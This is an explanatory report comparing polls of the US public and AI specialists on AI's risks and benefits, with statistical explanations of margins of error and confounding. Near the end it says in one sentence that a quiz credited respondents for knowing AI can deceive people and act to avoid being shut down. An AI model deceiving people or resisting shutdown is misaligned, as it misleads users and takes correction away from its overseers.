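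The table compares several questions about extinction caused by AI. The first three results are median estimates, while the last three are the shares of people who gave a particular answer.

| Pollster | Time span | Format | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rethink Priorities, US adults | By 2100 | Percentage | Median about 15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates | By 2100 | Percentage | Median 2% |
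| Forecasting Research Institute, same sample | By 2100 | 1 in X | Median 1 in 30 million |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 10 years | Words | 9% said at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 50 years | Words | 22% said at least moderately likely |
| YouGov, spring 2023 | No limit | Words | 44% said somewhat or very likely |

The rise from 9% to 22% is the clearest evidence that the time span affects answers, because Rethink Priorities changed only the number of years. YouGov's 44% fits this pattern, but "somewhat likely" may also be easier to agree with than "moderately likely". Even questions with the same deadline and a similar format can give very different medians, as the first two rows show. In the first of those surveys, the median was 15% but the most common answer was only about 1%, so a large group thought extinction very unlikely.

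Changing the time span doesn't always change people's answers, though. In its 2018 survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. It randomly assigned respondents a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none, and found no significant difference in their answers. One possible reason is that each person saw only one version. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' poll judged both 10 and 50 years, so they could compare the two and see that the second answer should be higher. Someone who sees only "in the next ten years" may overlook it and answer a simpler question, such as whether AI is dangerous.

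The ten-year limit in the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey may still have lowered its figure for AI. The centre suggests that Americans may have worried about advanced AI but expected the danger to come later. In the same survey, 12% thought that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Someone with that view could also rate harm from AI in the next ten years as unlikely without contradicting themselves.

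## How the public's expectations compare with those of specialists

Because wording changes the public's answers so much, the fairest way to compare the public with specialists is to ask both the same questions. Anthropic and Pew Research Center have done this for AI's benefits. The two groups have mostly answered different questions about catastrophic misuse, so that comparison is much rougher.

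### Nobel-level discoveries by 2030

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. Sacher and colleagues report that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, while the staff answered an internal poll that Anthropic did not weight.

The discovery was one of eight tasks on a list that also included everyday emails. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, explains that respondents judged when AI would be technically capable of each task, whether or not companies would use it that way. The phrase "able to" therefore leaves out most of what turns a capability into a benefit. People may not use the AI on the right problem, or the discovery may concern black holes rather than disease. Even a medical discovery can take years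 to reach patients. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but doctors could not get it in quantity until the 1940s.

Someone who expects the discovery isn't necessarily hopeful about it. Fritz Haber won a Nobel Prize for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which made cheap fertiliser possible, but he also directed Germany's first large poison gas attack. An Anthropic employee who thinks AI will be as good a chemist as Haber by 2030 may be more afraid of it than someone who expects it to do only simple tasks like writing emails. The 91% measures how capable the staff expect AI to become rather than how beneficial they expect it to be.

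The 39% also leaves out adults who said they didn't know. Between 12% and 21% gave that answer, depending on the question, and Anthropic excluded them from each result. Counting them would lower the share who expect the discovery to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

According to Park, the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, so they disagree mainly about how fast it will improve. On average, working adults thought AI would be able to do 28% of their own working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff said 75%. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1%. The public's 5.4% is about twice the usual US rate, so their answers look cautious only in comparison with the staff's.

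### AI experts and the public in 2024

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 US adults from Pew's random panel with those of 1,013 AI experts. Pew found the experts among US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as research. The public answered in August 2024 and the experts between August and October. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so those answers represent only the experts who replied.

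Eighty-four per cent of the experts and 44% of the public thought AI would have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years. On AI's impact on the United States as a whole, the answers were:

| Impact over the next 20 years | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 17% | 56% |
| Equally positive and negative | 33% | 23% |
| Negative | 35% | 15% |
| Not sure | 16% | 6% |

Experts are about 40 points more optimistic than the public on both questions. The public was most hopeful about medical care, and in both groups optimism about it was 27 or 28 points higher than optimism about AI's overall impact. The public seems to share the experts' view that medicine is one of AI's better uses, but has a much lower opinion of AI in general. Like Quinnipiac's "health care", Pew's "medical care" covers far more than discoveries.

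The summary of Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, describes the gap between the public and AI insiders as "night and day". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes two exceptions, elections and personal relationships, which both groups expect AI to damage.

### What AI has done since

In September 2026, about two years after Pew's survey and weeks after Anthropic's, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes another result from that month. Von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, had challenged AI companies to do a very long calculation from his old field, and Claude completed it about a month later. He had chosen a calculation because he had tried something similar and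 could judge its difficulty.

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but if solving a Millennium Prize problem counts as a Nobel-level discovery, AI made one within a month of Anthropic's survey. In that case, the 61% of adults with an opinion who hadn't expected one by 2030 would have been wrong. Park reports that when the pollster repeated the questions with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any item. If half of each sample answered about 2030, as in August, the margin of error on the change is about ±2.2 points before weighting, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The news from mathematics is a plausible explanation, though the survey can't confirm it.

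Claims of AI discoveries in biology have been more contentious. In September, Anthropic announced that AI agents in its biology lab had discovered an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). An expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If he is right, the AI deserves less credit for originality.

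AI has not yet cured anyone. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called this failure the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own. A mathematical proof is finished once people or computers have checked it, whereas a drug also needs trials, factories and doctors willing to prescribe it. Events so far therefore support what Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do, but they provide much less evidence about who was right on medical care, and Pew's question on that subject covers the period to 2044.

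### A Delphi panel on weapons and cyberattacks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, in this case three. In each round, the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw what the others had written, and could then revise their earlier answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest, and reading other people's reasons exposes disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a definition. However, the final answers aren't independent, so a persuasive but wrong argument can move the whole panel.

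Each expert picked the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

The category is much broader than catastrophic misuse. It covers AI-written malware and autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an expert who worries about ransomware would choose it. Some experts who fear engineered pathogens may instead have chosen "dangerous capabilities" (21.6%), which includes AI that can help develop weapons. Between 27% and 48% of the panel must have chosen at least one of the two.

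On average, experts who knew the field estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI's risks, and a 12% chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. A computer virus that shut down ports and banks could meet that standard without killing anyone, so the 21% covers more than attacks that kill a million people.

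The panel's estimates also look high when taken together. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years without new measures, and gave the other six more than 5%. These add up to more than two expected catastrophic harms, though one event could count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that biases may have inflated the judgements. They also cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of a far larger catastrophe, with about 800 million deaths, at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Members of the public who expected about eight of 15 global disasters within a decade had a similar problem.

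### What AI researchers worry about

People who study AI's risks are probably more willing than other researchers to spend three rounds rating those risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers more broadly. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed replies from 4,260, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. They borrowed some questions from 2023 surveys of the British public, including one by the Office for National Statistics.

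Researchers were more positive than the public about AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Nine per cent of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Eighty-seven per cent of researchers thought the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks, compared with 57% of the public, and most of that 57% thought the two were equal.

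The public and the researchers chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is only approximate because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the public surveys covered only Britain, although the British researchers answered much like the rest.

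The researchers also wrote down what worried them most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, made up 9.9%. Only about 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction. "Malicious use" covered any intentional harm by members of the public or criminals, so it includes everything from harassment to a nerve agent attack, and the share of researchers who had mass death in mind is unknown.

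Deliberate harm drew a similar share of attention from both groups. Weapons and cyberattacks made up about 9% of all the Delphi panel's picks, close to the public's 10.6%. The panel's 26.8% is not directly comparable with the public's figure because each panel member had three picks.

### The yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

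The increase, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, can sound large or small depending on how one reports it. It is a rise of 1.2 percentage points, which leaves a 98.5% chance that no such epidemic occurs in a given year, but it makes the danger five times as great. The risk also accumulates over time, and the table is based on the same chance each year.

| | Baseline | With the AI abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
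| Chance in one year | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Chance over ten years | 3% | 14% |
| Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic | 300 | 1,500 |

The last row is a minimum, since the threshold was 100,000 deaths and an epidemic could kill many more. Ruth, a member of the public who is terrified of an AI-assisted epidemic, puts the chance of one at 3% within ten years. The table implies that AI would add about 11 percentage points over the same period, so despite her fear, Ruth is much more optimistic than the median expert.

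Polls of the public could easily miss a change from 0.3% to 1.5%. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey, both estimates would have fallen in the lowest band.

An OpenAI model has already met one of the conditions by matching top virologists on the troubleshooting test, but the experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. Their estimate also assumed other abilities, and a model that answers a virologist's questions may be much less useful to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the risk for 2028, and new safeguards could lower it before then.

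*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result by a different method. It combines past cases with expert judgement in a simple model of epidemics started by a single attacker. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 / 0.0085), so the estimate depends heavily on how deadly the virus would be. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the report and arrived at similar medians.

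### Is the gap as large for harms as for benefits?

Most evidence suggests it is smaller. Pew asked the public and AI experts how likely several outcomes were over the next 20 years and how concerned they were about several harms. The table gives the share of each group who answered "extremely" or "very".

| Outcome | Public | Experts | Experts minus public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely: AI makes humans more productive | 17% | 74% | +57 |
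| Likely: AI makes humans happier | 6% | 22% | +16 |
| Likely: AI causes major harm to humans | 35% | 20% | −15 |
| Concerned: job losses | 56% | 25% | −31 |
| Concerned: people get inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | +4 |

Experts were less likely than the public to expect major harm, but the gap was much smaller than the one on productivity. It looks larger when measured by the share who called major harm unlikely, which was 46% of experts and 18% of the public. The gaps also varied by issue. Experts were much less worried than the public about jobs but slightly more worried about inaccurate information, and 61% of them expected AI to have a negative impact on elections, compared with 50% of the public.

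O'Donovan and colleagues cite another comparison, in which Bao, Calice and Brossard grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. Forty-one per cent of the scientists and 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits. A further 21% of scientists and 4% of the public were positive, while 10% and 25% were sceptical. If "positive" means high benefits with low risks and "sceptical" means the reverse, about 62% of scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits, while similar shares of each group (50% and 47%) saw high risks.

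Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes most people as finding AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it fear that it could destroy humanity. People who think of AI as a better search engine have little reason to expect either more cures or worse weapons from it. Those who expect it to become extremely powerful have reason to expect both, which helps to reconcile the optimism of Pew's experts with the alarm in AI companies.

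None of these comparisons isolates catastrophic misuse, and the few available numbers don't show that the public thinks it less likely than specialists do. The 400 US voters who put the chance of terrorists using AI weapons in the next decade or two above 50% gave a far higher figure than the 14% over ten years implied by the biosecurity experts' estimate. But an "AI weapon" could be a drone that kills three people, while the experts were judging epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths. In Seismic's survey, by contrast, the public expected AI to help biosecurity, but the question also covered natural pandemics. To measure the gap properly, a pollster would have to ask both groups about the same event, death toll and time period.

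### Different specialists, different interests

"Specialists" covers people with different knowledge and incentives. Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, which may help them see what is coming, but their employer sells those models and gains if others believe in them. In Pew's survey, even AI experts' views differed by workplace. Among those in private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, against 55% of those in universities. The gap was wider on trust, with 39% of company experts and 60% of university experts having little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

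Most AI researchers also know little about growing a virus, so their lack of alarm about major harm isn't strong evidence about biological weapons. Biosecurity experts know far more about that but may misjudge AI. Most of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected a model to take longer to match the virologists than it did. Their field also gets more money from governments and foundations when those funders fear an attack, and people who already fear one are more likely to enter it.

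Generalist forecasters have less at stake, and in an earlier tournament they were less pessimistic. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biorisk expert gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, compared with 0.8% for superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events. For human extinction from such pathogens, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. The experts also predicted more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000.

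## How the judgements differ by age, sex and other characteristics

Most gaps between demographic groups are far smaller than the gap of about 40 points between the public and AI experts. Pollsters rarely publish subgroup figures on catastrophic misuse. They publish more on science and medicine, and the most on AI in general. Attitudes to AI in general are a different subject, since someone who dislikes AI because it threatens her job may have no opinion about its use to make nerve agents.

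The closest figures on weapons come from *AI Crosstabs* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran on 10 and 11 June 2026. One question was about letting government experts test advanced AI models before release, to see whether the models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". Another made voters choose between a government that reviews models for such risks and one that avoids new review requirements and helps American companies develop AI quickly.

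| Group | Supports testing | Prefers safety review | Prefers speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All likely voters | 59% | 69% | 19% |
| Men | 64% | 66% | 25% |
| Women | 55% | 71% | 14% |
| Aged 18–34 | 51% | 55% | 28% |
| Aged 65 and over | 64% | 78% | 9% |
| College degree | 65% | 75% | 17% |
| No degree | 56% | 65% | 21% |
| Democrats | 56% | 74% | 18% |
| Republicans | 65% | 62% | 23% |

Both questions measure preferences rather than how likely people think an attack is. A voter who expects an AI-assisted attack might oppose testing because they distrust the government, and one who thinks an attack very unlikely might still want testing as a precaution.

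The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best figures on benefits, from its spring 2026 question about AI's impact on medical research and discoveries.

| Group | Expects a positive impact | Expects a negative impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 25% |
| Aged 30–49 | 55% | 19% |
| Aged 50–64 | 63% | 12% |
| Aged 65 and over | 63% | 9% |
| Democrats | 57% | 17% |
| Independents | 53% | 17% |
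| Republicans | 57% | 13% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 31% | 27% |
| Light users | 52% | 17% |
| Heavy users | 72% | 10% |

### How large a gap must be

The gap between two groups has a larger margin of error than either group's own figure, because chance can push the two figures in opposite directions. For simple random samples, the margin on the gap is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

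Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and about half of each worry about AI-assisted weapons. Each fraction under the root is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025, and they add up to 0.0005. The square root is about 0.0224, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0438, so a gap must exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If 52% of the women and 48% of the men worried, the difference could easily be due to chance. Weighting raises the threshold, which would be 5.7 points with Annenberg's design effect of 1.67.

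In the CBS News poll of May 2026, 73% of men and 70% of women said AI companies were encouraging AI's use for scientific and medical advances. With 992 men and 1,068 women in the weighted sample, that three-point gap is too small to show that men and women differ.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a Clearer Thinking study in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The study compared these ratings with a dozen personal traits, making about 190 comparisons. At the usual standard, about one comparison in 20 stands out by chance, which would be around ten here. The study used a stricter cutoff and reported only correlations stronger than 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one. It found 12 of these, while chance would produce fewer than one on average in a sample of that size.

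### Telling one characteristic from another

A gap can be real and still mislead. Suppose heavy users of AI worry less about AI-assisted attacks, and most heavy users are young men. Young people will then seem less worried than older people even if age makes no difference, as in these invented figures:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who are heavy users | 60% | 20% |
| Heavy users who worry | 30% | 30% |
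| Other people who worry | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone who worries | 38% | 46% |

The eight-point gap in the last row comes entirely from differences in AI use, an example of confounding. CBS News suggested a similar explanation in May, when 57% of under-30s and 66% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. It noted that younger people tend to be more familiar with AI.

Regression separates the two characteristics by fitting one equation to everybody's answers. In the invented example, the equation would be

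percentage who worry = *a* + *b* × (heavy user) + *c* × (under 40),

where each bracket equals 1 for people who fit the description and 0 for everyone else. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the squared errors in the predictions as small as possible. Here they are 50, −20 and 0. Because *c* compares younger and older people who use AI equally, a value of 0 means that age adds nothing once use is known. A third bracket could do the same for sex.

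Regression can separate the effects of age, sex and AI use only if the sample includes some older heavy users and some young people who rarely use AI. If every heavy user were a young man, there would be no way to tell which of the three traits explained his views. Regression also can't adjust for a trait that the pollster didn't measure, or show whether using AI calms people or calm people are more willing to use it.

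Clearer Thinking ran a regression of this kind on each participant's average concern. Its 12 traits were age, gender, education, knowledge of AI, three measures of conservatism, social class, income, how urban the person's area was, religiosity and spirituality. Only gender and spirituality had notable effects. Women scored about a quarter of a point higher than men who matched them on the other traits, and each step up in spirituality added 0.12 points.

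### Sex

In AIPI's results on weapons, support for testing was nine points higher among men than women, but preference for safety review was five points higher among women. AIPI's weighting makes its margins of error about a third wider than the simple formula gives, so chance could produce a gap of about eight points between the sexes. The first gap is just above that and the second is below it. More women than men were unsure about testing (22% against 14%), and among voters with an opinion, 74% of men and 71% of women supported it. More men than women wanted the government to put speed first, and this is the only clear difference between them.

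Among Clearer Thinking's participants, women tended to be slightly more concerned about autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose and kill their own targets. The correlation between being a woman and this concern was 0.17, so sex was associated with about 3% of the variation (0.17 squared). This isn't quite the same as concern about catastrophic misuse, because autonomous weapons also include drones used by armies.

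Women may therefore be slightly more worried about weapons than men. On science and medicine, the closest comparison is the three-point gap in the CBS poll. The differences are clearest on AI in general. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey in which 2,519 adults rated separately how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society. On risk, 51% of women and 45% of men chose one of the top two of five answers. On benefit, 22% of women and 30% of men did.

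McClain and colleagues found that 22% of men and 12% of women in the US public expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 63% of men and 36% of women among AI experts. The gap was wider among experts in percentage points (27 against 10), but in both groups men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be positive. Female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, so expertise made more difference than sex. Some of the gap between male and female experts may be due to the work they do rather than their sex, if the women were more likely than the men to work on ethics or policy instead of building AI systems.

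The gap between women and men in general attitudes to AI remains after controlling for other characteristics. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. With education, income, party, religiosity, use of AI, and attitudes to science and innovation held constant, women scored 0.27 points higher than men on a seven-point scale of concern and 0.28 points lower on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The concern scale covered eight outcomes, including faked election videos and robot carers, but did not cover weapons.

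### Age

Older voters were more likely than younger ones to favour protection against weapons and similar dangers. In the AIPI poll, 78% of those aged 65 and over preferred safety review, compared with 55% of those under 35. This gap is about twice what chance could produce.

Younger people were more likely to see great risk from AI in Eom and colleagues' survey. The share who put AI's risk to society in the top two categories fell with each older group, from 57% of people aged 18 to 25 to 44% of those aged 65 and over. Clearer Thinking, however, found no notable correlation between age and concern about autonomous weapons, or about any of the other 15 issues it covered. In another survey, the oldest group was the most eager for safety review. That is compatible with Eom and colleagues' result, because a young person can think AI very risky and doubt that the government would make it safer.

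The age gap is large on medicine. In the Annenberg survey, people aged 65 and over were 20 points more likely than under-30s to expect a positive impact on medical research (the margin of error on that gap is about ±11 points). The pattern was similar in the CBS poll, where 79% of the oldest group and 65% of the youngest thought companies were encouraging AI's use for scientific and medical advances.

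Differences in AI use can't explain this, because they would make younger people more positive than older people. In Annenberg's spring round, 43% of under-30s were heavy users, 45% were light users and 12% hadn't used AI in the past month. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 31%, 43% and 25%. If 72% of heavy users, 52% of light users and 31% of non-users in every age group expected a positive impact, about 58% of under-30s and 53% of the oldest group would expect one.

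Based on AI use alone, young people should have been about five points more hopeful than the oldest group. They were 20 points less hopeful, so the gap between young and old people who use AI equally is probably closer to 25 points. This calculation is cruder than a regression because the figures for each type of user mix young and old people, but it shows that confounding can hide part of a difference as well as create one.

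Surveys of general attitudes agree less about age. In Eom and colleagues' survey, people aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to call AI highly beneficial for society (31%) and those aged 65 and over the least likely (20%). Over half of the oldest group (54%) chose the middle answer, "somewhat beneficial". In the Annenberg survey, however, the oldest respondents were among the most hopeful about medical research. Someone who expects AI to improve medicine modestly might answer "somewhat beneficial" and also say in the Annenberg survey that AI's impact on medical research would be positive.

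In a Fox News poll, more voters under 30 thought AI hurt than thought it helped in every area listed. The same was true of voters aged 65 and over, except on global competitiveness.

In its 2018 survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI found that Millennials and younger adults supported AI's development more than older generations did, with ten other traits held constant. But in Annenberg's spring 2026 survey, 53% of under-30s said AI's overall impact on the country would be negative, compared with 32% of people aged 65 and over. Gallup reports that opinion cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that their concern was still rising in June.

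### Education and income

Graduates in the AIPI poll were nine points more likely than other voters to support testing and ten points more likely to prefer safety review. Both gaps are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Clearer Thinking found no notable link between education or income and concern about autonomous weapons, so any difference in concern about the danger itself is probably small.

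CBS News published its science and medicine figures by education only for white adults. Among them, 76% of graduates and 72% of non-graduates said companies were encouraging AI's use for scientific and medical advances, a gap well within the margin of error.

The pattern is clearer for general attitudes, where more educated people tend to see more benefit but not less danger. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 48% of both graduates and people with no more than a high school education put the risk to society in the top two categories, while 28% of graduates and 21% of the less educated group put the benefit there. Similarly, in Palm and colleagues' regression, each level of education added 0.11 points to the score for whether benefits outweigh risks, but education made no clear difference to concern.

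Jobs are an exception. In the Anthropic survey, worry about job loss was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high school education. Taken alone, this result would give the misleading impression that education makes people more afraid of AI in general.

The rest of the evidence on income is about AI in general. Fox News found that 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, compared with 43% of all voters. Eom and colleagues found that 68% of people in households earning at least $200,000 supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 46% of those in households earning below $35,000. But richer people also tend to be more educated. When Palm and colleagues held education constant, income made no clear difference to whether people thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and higher earners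 were slightly more concerned than others.

The Centre for the Governance of AI got a different result in 2018. It found that 57% of graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with no more than a high school education. Support was 59% in households earning above $100,000 and 33% in those earning below $30,000. Education and income both still predicted support in its regression. The two studies measured different outcomes and accounted for different traits, so they don't settle whether income matters apart from education.

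### Party

In AIPI's two questions, Republicans were nine points more likely than Democrats to support testing, but Democrats were 12 points more likely to prefer safety review. The first gap is slightly smaller than its margin of error and the second slightly larger. The question about testing described something the federal government was already doing under President Trump, while the other presented review as the alternative to letting companies move quickly. Both questions mentioned biological weapons and nuclear attacks, so the reversal can't come from one party fearing such weapons more.

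The Anthropic survey also suggests that this subject is not very partisan. Democrats and Republicans differed by only three points on how heavily the government should be involved in national security, the smallest gap among the eight areas of AI policy in the survey.

In the Annenberg survey, 57% of both Republicans and Democrats expected AI to have a positive impact on medicine, but more Republicans expected a "very positive" one (33% against 24%). Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say in a CBS News poll that companies were encouraging AI's use for scientific and medical advances (79% against 70%).

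Whether the parties differ on AI in general depends on the survey. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans put the risk to society in the top two categories. In the same month, Clearer Thinking found no effect of political alignment on overall concern. Its regression included three overlapping measures of conservatism, which can hide an effect by splitting it among them. But Clearer Thinking also compared conservatism with each concern separately and found notable correlations only for inequality (−0.22) and bias (−0.16), so the overlap probably isn't hiding much.

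Eleven months later, in September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. Ortutay and Sanders report that in another poll from the same month, worries about AI were shared across party lines. Both findings can be true, since most Republicans may be worried even if they are less likely than Democrats to choose the strongest answer.

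The partisan gap may have opened during the year. Rutgers, which asked the same question in both years, also found that Democrats had lost confidence in AI and Republicans had gained it. But Eom and colleagues' question differed from YouGov's, so the wording may explain part of the change from two points to 24. In 2018, by contrast, Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did. More recently, Fox News found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

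### Religion

There is little evidence on religion. In Clearer Thinking's study, people who called themselves spiritual were more concerned about autonomous weapons. The correlation of 0.25 was the strongest the study found between any trait and any concern, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Spirituality also had a correlation of 0.20 with concern about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), though that concern is closer to loss of control than to misuse. Religiosity had no notable link with either concern.

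Palm and colleagues found that more religious people were more concerned about AI in general. Each step on a seven-point scale of religiosity was associated with 0.08 more points of concern, so a very religious person scored about half a point higher than someone who was not religious at all. That is nearly twice the difference between women and men. Religiosity was not clearly related to whether people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Several of the outcomes involved robots that become conscious or take over caring for people, which might trouble religious respondents more than a weapon would.

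On benefits, the available findings cover only general attitudes to AI, and those on religion conflict. Fox News found Catholics more favourable to AI than voters as a whole (52% against 43%). In the 2018 regression by the Centre for the Governance of AI, people with no religious affiliation supported AI's development more than Christians did. Catholics may differ from other Christians, and opinion may have changed since 2018.

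### Use and knowledge of AI

People who use AI heavily judge both its dangers and its benefits differently from others. In the Anthropic survey, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day for both work and personal purposes were less worried than the general public about each of the 20 listed harms, including terrorism. The size of the gap on terrorism is unknown, but 46% of people who used AI daily at work were worried about cognitive dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work.

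These heavy users were disproportionately young, male, urban, employed and college-educated, so confounding is a serious possibility. Nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic thinks this outlook probably explains their lower worry. Despite being less worried, 74% of them supported government involvement in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents.

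Heavy users in the Annenberg survey were 41 points more likely than non-users to expect AI to have a positive impact on medical research. Non-users split almost evenly between expecting good (31%) and harm (27%), and 23% were unsure, compared with 5% of heavy users.

At least part of the difference in general attitudes between users and non-users of AI tools remains in a regression analysis. Palm and colleagues found that using a tool such as ChatGPT was associated with scores 0.26 points lower on concern and 0.65 points higher on whether benefits outweigh risks. Use was therefore more closely linked to seeing benefits than to being less concerned. Their published model has no separate term for age, so some of the link could still come from younger people using these tools more.

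Differences by knowledge of AI follow a very different pattern. For the Future of Life Institute's survey, Bryson Gillette gave respondents a 16-question test on what AI can already do and sorted them by score.

| Called it a good reason | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To develop: curing diseases | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Not to develop: military surveillance and automated weapons | 69% | 61% | 52% |
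| Not to develop: potential extinction of humanity | 79% | 65% | 48% |

People who scored well on knowledge of what AI can do saw both more benefit and more danger in it, whereas Anthropic's heavy users were less worried than other people. Using AI a lot evidently doesn't mean knowing what it can do, since Bryson Gillette found that frequent users and self-described experts had views closer to those of the low scorers.

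The test may have produced some of this pattern. Respondents earned credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so a suspicious respondent who guessed would have scored well on those questions. Age and education may have contributed too. Among the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college, while 78% of the low scorers had no college education.

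Clearer Thinking asked participants to rate their own knowledge and found no relationship between those ratings and their concern. Only 10 of the 403 called themselves experts, too few to tell whether experts differ from everyone else.

### Agreement across groups

Despite these differences, the groups agree on a lot. Every group in the AIPI table preferred safety review to speed, by at least 27 points. In the Annenberg survey, more people expected good than harm for medical research in every age group and party. Job loss was the top fear in Anthropic's survey in every state, with the share worried ranging from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and in both parties (67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans).

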